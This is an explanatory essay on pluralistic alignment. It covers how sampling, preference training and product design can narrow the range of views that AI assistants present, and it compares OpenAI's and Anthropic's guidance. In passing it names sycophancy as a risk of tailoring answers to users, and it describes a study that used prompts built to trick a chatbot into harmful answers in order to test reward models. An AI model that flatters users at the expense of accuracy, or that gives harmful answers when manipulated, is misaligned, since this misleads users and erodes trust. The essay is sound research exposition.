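# Designing AI systems that support cultural and normative diversity instead of averaging it

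## How AI systems can narrow the range of views and values

People differ in how they live and what they think is right, but many now take questions about both to the same few AI assistants. When an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions, summarises documents, adapts to its user or helps with writing, it can serve people with different values or push them all towards one answer. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety homogenisation. Whether variety has been lost depends on the comparison. An assistant's answers may be less varied than those of a hundred neighbours but more varied than the single leaflet in a doctor's waiting room. Anyone who claims homogenisation therefore has to state what has become less varied (answers, users or finished works) and compared with what.

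Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to prevent this narrowing by design, treating human disagreement as part of what a model should capture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by over 100 independent experts, describes it as an effort to represent and balance groups' differing and sometimes conflicting preferences. Designers can have a model present several views in one answer, take up a view the user names, or give answers that match the spread of opinion in a population.

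### How a language model produces an answer

A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and adds them one by one. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. A setting called temperature controls the draw. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that values below one concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, values above one spread it out, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token.

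Suppose someone asks where a frail parent should live, and the model must reply with one of three options. (A real answer takes hundreds of draws, but one is enough to show the effect.) To apply a temperature T, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Temperature | Care home | In with the child | Own home, with visits |
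|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every row comes from the same trained model. A user who asks at temperature zero gets "care home" and cannot tell that the other two options together had 60 per cent of the probability. For this reason, *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends testing a prompt at several temperatures.

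Turning up the temperature is a poor remedy by itself because it leaves every token possible, and each token chosen affects the ones after it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that with a 3 per cent chance of an implausible token at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain one. A common precaution is to sample from only the k most likely tokens. But a fixed k doesn't suit every sentence. It keeps tokens that make no sense after "The capital of France is" and may discard good ones after "The story begins with".

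The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, producing a "base model" that has learned a broad range of patterns. Post-training adapts this model for use, largely through preference training, which adjusts it to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the classic procedure. People rank pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict those rankings by scoring how much people will like an answer. The developer then tunes the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains on the ranked pairs directly. In constitutional AI, another method, the model critiques and revises its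 own outputs against written principles, so the results depend heavily on who wrote the principles and how well.

"Human preferences" in this context are the preferences of the annotators who rank outputs. But Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that these annotators often apply values chosen by a project manager or client. When annotators disagree, a single score must still rank the answers, which can favour whatever most of them like.

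A language model's output can lose variety before anyone uses the model. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) traces this loss to three causes. The training data under-represent some groups. Generative models then over-produce the dominant patterns in those data and drop rarer ones, an effect known as mode collapse. Post-training narrows the output further, partly on purpose, to remove dangerous behaviour, and partly as a side effect.

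### What a product adds to the model

The model is only one part of what people use. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Each of these additions changes the text the model uses to calculate its probabilities.

One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the system prompt in its Claude apps supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Another is memory, which is information from a user's past conversations that the system stores and adds to later requests. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists possible sources including past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and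 connected apps such as Gmail. The system can also use remembered details to word a web search, so it may run different searches for two people who ask for a restaurant.

Retrieval and summarising both leave material out. In retrieval, the model fetches outside material, such as search results or a company's records, while composing its reply. If a search returns five pages, all by care-home operators, the model has little material for describing families who manage without care homes. If four of five pages agree, a short summary may drop the fifth.

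### Four places where variety can disappear

A woman writes to an assistant: "My mother is 84 and can't manage alone any more. What should I do?" Variety in views and values can be lost at four points after that, and a designer who fixes one may not fix the others.

Narrowing within an answer is a matter of coverage, the share of a defined set of views or options that the answer includes. The reply might compare care homes by price, staffing and distance but leave out taking the mother in, dividing the work among siblings, or the view that her wish to stay put outweighs her safety. Even a long reply in rich language can omit these. Rios-Sialer makes this distinction, noting that a text may have a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially one meaning.

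A model can also lose variety across repeated answers. A user who asks the same question again in a new conversation may receive the same plan in different words, which *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) calls intra-model repetition. This can happen even when each answer covers the options well, since a model can give the same balanced list of six options every time. Conversely, a model might recommend a different single option on each attempt, so that its answers together cover the range but anyone who asks only once sees just one option.

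Other users ask the same question. One has a large family nearby and regards care by strangers as a disgrace. Another lives abroad and has a mother who would hate to depend on her children. If both get the same reply as the first woman, there is no variety between users. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, observes that good dialogue should vary from user to user while staying consistent for each one. Tailoring also has risks. A system that infers from a user's surname that she has a duty to take her parents in is stereotyping. One that detects her exhaustion and endorses whatever she already leans towards is showing sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or balance.

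The last place where narrowing occurs is in what people go on to write or believe. The woman uses the assistant to draft a message to her brothers. The message opens with safety because the assistant's reply did, and it sounds less like her than usual. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that such help can mask the small markers of culture, region, emotion and identity in a person's language, and that the influence extends beyond users. Her brothers, who never used the assistant, now argue within its framing. This loss is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what she would have written or thought on her own. It can happen even when the assistant gives varied answers, since people may receive six options and nearly all take the first.

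### Averages, majorities, common answers and compromises

Critics often complain that AI systems "average" human opinion, but the systems sometimes do something else, and the difference affects who loses. In a hypothetical survey, 100 people answer the care question and say how many days a week the child should personally provide care. Forty favour a care home and say none. Thirty-five would take the parent in and say seven. Twenty-five would keep the parent in her own home and visit on two days.

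The average is (40 × 0 + 35 × 7 + 25 × 2) ÷ 100, or 2.95 days. Nobody proposed three days, so an answer built on the average represents none of the hundred people. The most common answer is the care home, with 40 supporters, and a model that had learned these proportions would give it every time at temperature zero. Yet 60 of the 100 want the parent in a private household, so a majority rejects the most common answer. Stating the majority view ("keep her out of a care home") would leave out the 40 and obscure the large difference between visiting twice a week and giving up a spare room and perhaps a job.

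A compromise might have the mother stay in her own home, with a paid carer on weekdays and her daughter there at weekends. All three camps could perhaps live with that. But the compromise omits their reasoning, including the fact that someone who believes children owe their parents a home has conceded a moral point. That omission may be acceptable for a family that must settle on one plan, but it makes the compromise wrong as an account of what people think.

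Longer texts pose a further problem, because the single most probable text is often unlike the texts people typically produce. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs, and ordinary sequences contain about 40 tails. Similarly, text generated by always choosing the most likely next token is not an average of human writing. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* calls this mismatch between probable and typical text the likelihood trap, and describes text generated this way as flat and prone to loops.

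### One person's range and the group's variety

Whether a system narrows or widens what people see depends on the measure used. Individual range is the number of different topics, options or views that one person encounters, while variety between users is how much people differ from each other in what they receive or write. A system can increase one while reducing the other.

Suppose four readers each read about a different topic, so the group covers four topics. A new service then gives all four readers the same three topics. Each can truthfully report reading more widely than before, but the group now covers only three topics, and no one reads about a topic that the others don't.

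In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) showed how recommender systems, such as "customers who bought this also bought", can narrow the range of products people buy. In their simplest model, customers choose between a white product and a black one, and the recommender suggests whichever has sold more. A customer picks white with probability p without a suggestion, and accepts a suggestion with probability r. While white is ahead, the chance that the next sale is white is p(1 − r) + r. If customers have no preference (p = 0.5) and accept 40 per cent of suggestions, that chance is 70 per cent, so a lead that began by luck tends to persist. With many products, a recommender can introduce each customer to products she had never heard of while steering similar customers to the same ones.

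An assistant that gives everyone the same five options for an ageing parent could have the same effect. Most users would learn of something new, but families might still grow more alike in what they try. Heavy tailoring can do the opposite. If the four readers go back from three shared topics to one each, the group regains its fourth topic but each reader sees only one. People fear this pattern when they talk about selective exposure, in which someone mostly seeks or receives information that agrees with their existing beliefs. How often real feeds and assistants produce either pattern is an empirical question. In principle, a wide range of options helps a person facing a decision, but a society also needs variety between its members if it wants some of them to have tried something different.

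### When agreement is useful

Much convergence is welcome. If the woman asks how many of her mother's tablets are safe to take in a day, she needs the same correct answer that everybody else with that prescription gets. Dhingra argues that whether variation in a model's output is good or bad depends on the purpose of the task. When asked how to manage severe chronic pain, a model should give the same verified medical facts and avoid dangerous doses every time, but still offer a range of treatments. Similarly, answers to the care question should not vary on the rules about who may sign for a parent or on the signs of a stroke, but they can vary on whether to move the mother.

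*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests by what a user would count as a meaningful difference between responses. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" can get any correct answer. The number of divisors of 196 is always nine, but showing different methods of finding it may help a learner. A riddle should vary in its creative elements, and requests for advice or opinions call for different views. Sorting requests this way helps avoid both too little variety and too much, since a model pushed to be diverse about everything could misrepresent historical events.

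Answers about shared conventions also need to agree, but only for the people who share them. Everyone in a country needs the same emergency number, but a traveller abroad may need a different one. A business likewise wants its chatbot to give one answer on refunds.

However, the boundary between fact and value is open to dispute. Rios-Sialer objects that calling an output a hallucination, the usual term for a plausible falsehood, already applies somebody's standard of what is valid. This objection is weak when the output is a wrong dosage, but stronger when a model presents one society's idea of a "normal" family as plain information. Developers also cannot easily limit consistency to the questions that need it. Dhingra notes that training for one objective reshapes the model's whole range of outputs, so work that makes answers on medicines more consistent may also make answers on family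 duty more alike.

### Many users, few models

An AI system can give the same advice to a large part of the world at once, far more people than a newspaper columnist or a family doctor reaches. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most organisations therefore build on a model that somebody else trained.

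Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models or data. The concern arose over decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes an applicant who is shut out of a market because every employer or lender uses the same algorithm, which gives her a low score. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) treats such shared systems as bottlenecks in people's access to opportunity. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the concern to foundation models, the broadly trained models that developers adapt to many tasks. If nearly all products in a field are built on one or two of these models, a quirk in one can appear across the field.

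People can ignore advice but not a loan decision, so the comparison with hiring is loose. An odd view of elder care in one popular model would not exclude anyone from anything, but it would reach many families at once, and none of them would see that the others had received it. A company can also change what all its users receive by editing a few lines of a system prompt. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT. This commitment does not cover unintentional slant.

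Switching to a rival assistant widens the range of views a user sees only if the rival answers differently. Models trained on much the same text and tuned to similar ratings may give similar answers, a pattern that *Artificial Hivemind* calls inter-model homogeneity.

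## Deciding which diversity to support, and whose

A developer who wants to avoid this sameness first has to decide what a model should do when people disagree, and whose disagreement counts. These decisions determine what the developer trains for and whether the resulting product counts as a success or a failure.

### One question under three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three things a designer might mean by a pluralistic model. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented population, 50 per cent want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep access as it is.

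Under Overton pluralism, a model sets out the range of reasonable views in one answer. It would describe all three positions on car-free streets, for example. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept it.

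Steerable pluralism means the model faithfully adopts a stated perspective when asked. A resident might tell it to put access for people with limited mobility first. Its answer should then follow from that priority, perhaps by backing car-free streets only where adapted vehicles can still get through. If the model mentions wheelchairs but then makes its usual case for expanding car-free streets, it has not adopted the resident's priority.

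Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers occur, over many samples, as often as they do in a stated population. Wu and Bodhwani write this as:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and g is the group the model should match. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the right side is the share of people in the group who give it. Across 100 new conversations, the model's answer would be broad expansion about 50 times, exemptions about 30 times and the status quo about 20 times. This is a sensible way to try out a survey question before paying for a real poll. It is a strange way to advise residents, because each would get only one of these opinions.

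A model that puts the full range of perspectives into every answer cannot also vary its answers as a population does, so the two aims can conflict. Dhingra reports that current models tend to pack several perspectives into each answer, which leaves less variety between answers.

### Whose disagreement counts

The 50 per cent figure means little unless we know whom it describes. Residents, commuters who drive in and shopkeepers on the affected streets would probably split differently. A model's reference population is the people whose judgements determine whether it represents disagreement correctly, and they need not be its users. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctors use a model to take clinical notes, and add that there is no formula for deciding which of these indirect stakeholders to put first.

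Wu and Bodhwani sort reference populations into aggregate populations, countries or regions, and subgroups defined by traits such as age or gender. One survey can supply figures for all of them, but a model that matches the figures for one may miss those for another. In their hypothetical example, two equally large groups choose between two options. Option A has the support of 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, and the model reverses these shares. It therefore matches the overall support of 50 per cent but misses each group's figure by 60 percentage points.

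| | People who choose A | Model's answers that choose A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of shares are. To calculate it, take the difference for each option, ignore the sign, add the differences up and halve the result:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

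For either group the distance is ½ (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6, so 60 per cent of the model's answers would have to switch to match the group. Over the whole population the two errors cancel and the distance is zero. Wu and Bodhwani offer this as a mathematical possibility and do not report a real model that behaves this way, but a developer who checked only the total could not rule it out. If the groups were drivers and cyclists, the model would pass the check while giving the drivers' views to anyone who asked what cyclists think.

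Dividing people into ever finer groups does not solve the problem, because each group ends up with too few respondents. A survey of 1,000 people, split by five age bands, two genders and four religions, leaves an average of 25 people in each group. If about half of those 25 favour car-free streets, the true share in that group could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. A model that does not allow for this sampling error will show differences between groups that do not exist. Wu and Bodhwani point out that faithful representation includes preserving agreement between groups where it exists.

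### Matching the aim to the product

A question with a verified answer calls for none of the three aims. On contested politics, Overton pluralism is a good default, because someone who asks about car-free streets usually isn't asking for a software company's advice on how to vote. A student who wants the strongest case for one side needs a steerable model. Distributional pluralism would serve both people badly, because each would hear a side chosen at random.

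When giving personal advice, a model can start with a range of options and then narrow it. Sorensen and colleagues observe that models often give advice confidently but inconsistently, and that this advice affects users' later judgements. They favour presenting several judgements so that people deliberate. For example, a woman deciding about her mother's care would first see the main options. Once she says that her mother's wish to stay at home comes first, the model should plan around that. Doing this well is little evidence of pluralism in general, because a system can predict one user's preferences accurately and still misrepresent how a population disagrees.

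In creative work, variety between answers usually matters more than balance within a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that distributional pluralism may help in creative domains, but it fits brainstorming only loosely. Dhingra notes that people who brainstorm want rare ideas from the "long tail". A model that offered common ideas as often as people have them would be distributionally pluralistic but would disappoint a novelist looking for unusual ones.

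Acting on someone's behalf is different again, because an agent cannot book the care home and also leave it unbooked. If one person bears the consequences, steering to that person's instructions is the obvious aim. If several people do, the designer needs a rule for combining their interests. Suppose three residents rate two street plans out of ten. The broad closure scores 9, 9 and 1, and the plan with exemptions scores 6, 6 and 5. The closure has the higher average (6.3 against 5.7), but its least satisfied resident is far worse off. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas with a setting, α, for how strongly to count inequality:

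w = [ (1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is resident i's score and n is the number of residents. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average and selects the closure. At α = 1 it becomes the geometric mean and selects the exemptions. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score matters, and the formula still selects the exemptions. The designer could not determine which α to use by collecting more data about the residents.

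Consulting a community may not reveal a clear preference. *LIVS* (2025), a dataset of community preferences about images of public spaces, reports that roughly half of the comparisons between designs came out neutral, and attributes this to persistent tensions. Some neutral answers may reflect indifference. Either way, the data give a model no preferred design to learn in those comparisons.

Organisations also use models to decide on their behalf, and they expect the model to apply their own policy. Weller and Barkett (2026) tested whether models do so in *Whose Alignment?*. They used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial to estimate how much weight the court and each of ten models gave to case features such as delay or access to a lawyer. They then compared each model's weights with the court's on a scale from 1 (the same pattern) through 0 (unrelated)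 to −1 (opposite). Without guidance, the models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. When the prompt described the court's weighting, eight of the ten moved closer to it, and the gain was statistically significant for three that had started poorly aligned.

The results were different for credit decisions. On a balanced set of 600 German consumer loans, five models approved between 5.5 and 68 per cent of applicants, although all were right only about half the time. Describing the bank's policy to the models helped little, and none scored above 0.21 on Weller and Barkett's measure. A high score would not have been desirable, because in the bank's historical decisions the applicant's sex and marital status carried about as much weight as length of employment, and being a foreign worker carried nearly as much. Weller and Barkett therefore argue that their measure can be used to calibrate a model when the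 policy is legitimate, and should be used to audit the policy when it may not be.

### What would show that a model meets its aim

To measure Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity. Coverage is the share of the reference population's views that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people in that population support. Suppose an answer about car-free streets gives four positions, and two of them are among the three that residents hold. Coverage is two thirds and validity is one half. Without the validity check, a developer could raise the coverage score by having the model invent positions.

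Steering should be checked against independent evidence about the perspective. Suppose a model's default answers are at a distance of 0.4 from a group's survey answers. If the distance falls to 0.1 when the user names the group, the steering worked. If it rises to 0.6, the model has responded to the group's name with something closer to a caricature. The improvement should hold when the instruction is reworded, and the answers should barely change on questions where the group agrees with everyone else. No survey supplies a target for a condition such as "put access first", so people have to judge whether the model's answer follows from it.

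Distributional pluralism requires a low total variation distance between the model's answers and the group's, but a model can meet that requirement and still omit a minority's answer. If a group splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three answers and the model splits 70, 30 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten holds. The result also depends on whether researchers sample many replies, read off the probability of the first token or ask the model to estimate percentages. Even when the model matches how often people hold a view, none of these methods shows that it can give their reasons.

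Researchers have tested some of these aims more than others. Wu and Bodhwani found 38 pairings of an aim with a reference population in the studies they reviewed. Only four concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

### Who decides what is reasonable

The definition counts an answer as reasonable if it has either evidence or wide support. A popular but false belief can therefore qualify, unless the designer first checks whether the question has a correct answer. Without that check, the result is false balance, in which a model presents a settled factual matter as an open debate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this. Popular support and strength of evidence need separate labels, because readers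 may take "four in ten people believe this" as a reason to believe it. The question about streets, like the one about a parent's care, mixes facts with values. A city can measure whether a closure reduces traffic, but it can't measure how much a driver's convenience should count.

Selecting views by popularity can also exclude too much. If a designer admits only views with at least 5 per cent support, an answer about car-free streets may omit a position held mainly by wheelchair users, although they know more than most people about how a closure would affect them.

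In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls expected free people who reason carefully to go on disagreeing about religion and the good life. He called people reasonable if they were willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, provided others did too. By that standard, a view that denies some residents equal standing is unreasonable however popular it is, and an unpopular view may be reasonable. Critics reply that the idea of "fair terms" already contains liberal values. They have a point, but a threshold of 5 per cent also rests on a value judgement, which is harder to see.

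### Plural values, universal rights and neutrality

Value pluralists have the most direct case for designing around disagreement. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that ultimate values such as liberty and equality can conflict and that no common scale ranks them. If he was right, two residents can disagree about car-free streets without either being mistaken, and an assistant that gives a single verdict hides a real choice. An old objection is that pluralism leaves no grounds for rejecting any value. Berlin answered in later essays that human values are many but finite, and that people can understand and criticise values they do not share.

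But his view is awkward for engineers. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that tests which trade values off against each other assume a common scale, which many value pluralists deny exists. A designer can answer that any system that acts will make some trade-off, and that publishing the weights at least lets people contest them. That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes the weights for measurements.

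Defenders of universal rights worry that supporting a group's values can harm some of its members. If a community expects daughters to give up paid work to care for their parents, an assistant steered to "her community's values" might tell a daughter who asks for advice to resign. Distributional pluralism would not protect her either, because it reproduces opinions in proportion to how common they are, including harmful ones. Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), argued that policies which protect a minority culture can strengthen the men who already hold power within it. On this view, the daughter has a right to decide how to live, even if her neighbours disagree.

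The standard reply is that particular people wrote the lists of rights too, and that outsiders have often misjudged practices that members value. But this reply depends on members agreeing with each other. Daughters who refuse are members too, and some of them appeal to rights. For such cases, Sorensen and colleagues suggest an Overton window within the group. The assistant could tell the daughter that many in her community expect this sacrifice, that others in it reject the expectation, and what the law entitles her to. Any product that adapts its answers by country needs the same caution, because every national norm has dissenters within the country.

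Sceptics doubt that an assistant can be neutral in these disputes, because somebody chooses which views to list, in what order and in whose vocabulary ("car-free" and "closed to traffic" describe the same street). In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that governments should not even try to be neutral between good and bad ways of life, since a free life requires worthwhile options. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral, but consider it fairer than the alternative.

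Raz's argument about governments also applies poorly to companies, because voters cannot remove an AI company that promotes the wrong way of life. The sceptics' point still allows some answers to be less slanted than others. A developer can ask supporters of each position whether an answer states their case fairly, and correct it if one side regularly says no.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

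OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context can override them without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI justifies this chain of command by its respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

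OpenAI writes in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that models should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. In an earlier version, according to the commentator thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the user-level defaults included taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Users and developers can explicitly override these defaults, so a campaign group could build an assistant that argues only its side. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of a developer's instructions.

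OpenAI also sets limits on steering. It prohibits using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". In its own consumer products, personalisation and localisation may override guidelines but nothing above them, except that localisation may go further where the law requires it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Spec on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This is directly relevant to false balance, since a user may ask for "both sides" of an issue that has only one.

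In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. It should make the best case for most viewpoints on request but not share its own opinions on issues such as abortion, much as most professionals who deal with the public don't. It should still be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. Operators, the businesses that build on Claude, may change these defaults within the document's other constraints.

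Both companies default to Overton pluralism on contested questions and allow steerable pluralism within limits. They differ more in method. OpenAI assigns each rule a level of authority, which makes it easier to predict what a user can change. Askell and Carlsmith rely more on the model's judgement, which they expect to handle unforeseen cases better. They admit that their approach to ethics "is not fully neutral", and aim for value judgements that a wide range of people could be reasonably comfortable with.

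Users may not get the behavior these documents describe. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

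## Why training on pooled preferences favours one answer

Even developers who want a model to represent disagreement usually train it with a method that treats disagreement as noise. A minority's preference can disappear when developers convert raters' choices into scores, or later when they tune the model to those scores. But several studies from 2026 find that a model loses much of its variety before preference training starts.

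### From choices to scores

A comparison records only which of two answers somebody preferred. To turn many comparisons into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the chance that a rater picks a is:

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The predicted chance that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, gives the higher-scoring answer 60 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

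The formula has no term for the rater. It gives the same gap of 0.41 whether a 60:40 result comes from a hundred people who find the answers almost equally good and waver between them, or from 60 people who firmly want a and 40 who firmly want b.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the standard the rater applied. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained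 only on the harmlessness choices and 25 per cent for the model trained on both. The pooled model had no information about which standard each rater had used, so it learned a blend that neither group had applied.

### How everyone's second choice wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here means by their average win rate against the other options. This happens because, when the model's scores best fit the data, the total wins they predict for each option equal the wins it actually had. An option with more total wins therefore needs a higher score, no matter who supplied those wins.

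Suppose raters compare four answers about where an ageing parent should live: a care home (A), her own home with paid visits (B), a flat near the family (C) and her child's home (D). Half the raters rank them A, B, C, D, and the other half rank them D, B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| B | 50% | – | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
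| C | 50% | 0% | – | 50% | 0.33 |
| D | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | 0.50 |

B wins, although nobody ranks it first. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and D, and −0.53 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 63 per cent of raters prefer B to A, but they actually split evenly. B's lead depends entirely on the list including C, which nobody prefers to B. Without C, the other three options tie at 0.50.

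A reward model applies this compromise to every user, even though half would prefer A and the other half D.

The same rule can also overrule a majority, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. If 60 per cent of raters rank three options A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival by 60 to 40, for an average win rate of 0.60. B wins only 40 per cent of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C, so it averages 0.70 and gets the top score.

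Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to US colleges. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes an answer one point less useful to each of 80 richer users and 20 points more useful to each of 20 poorer users. The mention adds an average of 3.2 points per user, but answers that include it lose 80 per cent of their comparisons, so training removes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They warn that the opposite policy, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

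The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two options, and a reward model free to give each option any score. Real training meets none of these conditions. Raters see a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and a neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores. The result therefore describes a tendency of pooled training, not its exact outcome. When hidden differences between raters affect every option in the same random way, pooling is harmless because it ranks the options in the same order as their average benefit.

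### How 60:40 becomes 98:2

So far the raters' disagreement has become a set of scores. The developer now tunes the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Researchers call the model's probabilities over answers its policy, written π, and the starting model's probabilities π₀. Training maximises

average r(y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out, the policy that does best on this objective is

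π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b removes Z:

π(a) / π(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If raters split 60:40, the Bradley-Terry gap r(a) − r(b) is ln 1.5. If the starting model gives both answers the same probability, the first factor is 1 and the ratio becomes 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the ratio is 1.5, which matches the raters' 60:40 split. At β = 0.1 it is 1.5^10, or about 58, so the model gives the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time. This is like applying a low temperature to the raters' shares, except that a user cannot undo it with a setting. With no penalty, even a 51:49 split would produce the majority's answer every time.

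The result also depends on the starting model. The last column below repeats the calculation for a model that initially gives the majority's answer only 20 per cent of the time.

| Penalty weight β | Majority answer, from an equal start | Majority answer, from a 20% start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

A large β preserves the starting model's bias, while a small β exaggerates the majority's lead. Xiao and colleagues show that the policy is guaranteed to match the proportion of raters who prefer each answer only when β is 1 and the starting model treats all valid answers as equally likely. No real language model meets the second condition. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, one answer in each pair was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because a longer answer's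 probability is the product of more token probabilities.

The derivation also assumes that the scores capture the 60:40 split exactly, that training runs until it reaches the optimum, and that the model can represent any set of probabilities. Stopping training early weakens the effect. Limits on what the model can represent can strengthen it, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses training where each answer either passes or fails. Ideally, the model would keep all the passing answers in their original proportions. If it cannot represent that distribution, a small β pushes it towards giving one passing answer almost every time.

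### Raters like what they have read before

In the 60:40 example, raters have a real difference of opinion. Training can also narrow a model's answers when raters think several are equally good, because people tend to like text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this tendency in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and used two base models to measure how predictable each answer's wording was. Raters gave the more predictable answers higher marks for helpfulness. The estimated weight on predictability, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, where zero would mean no such preference.

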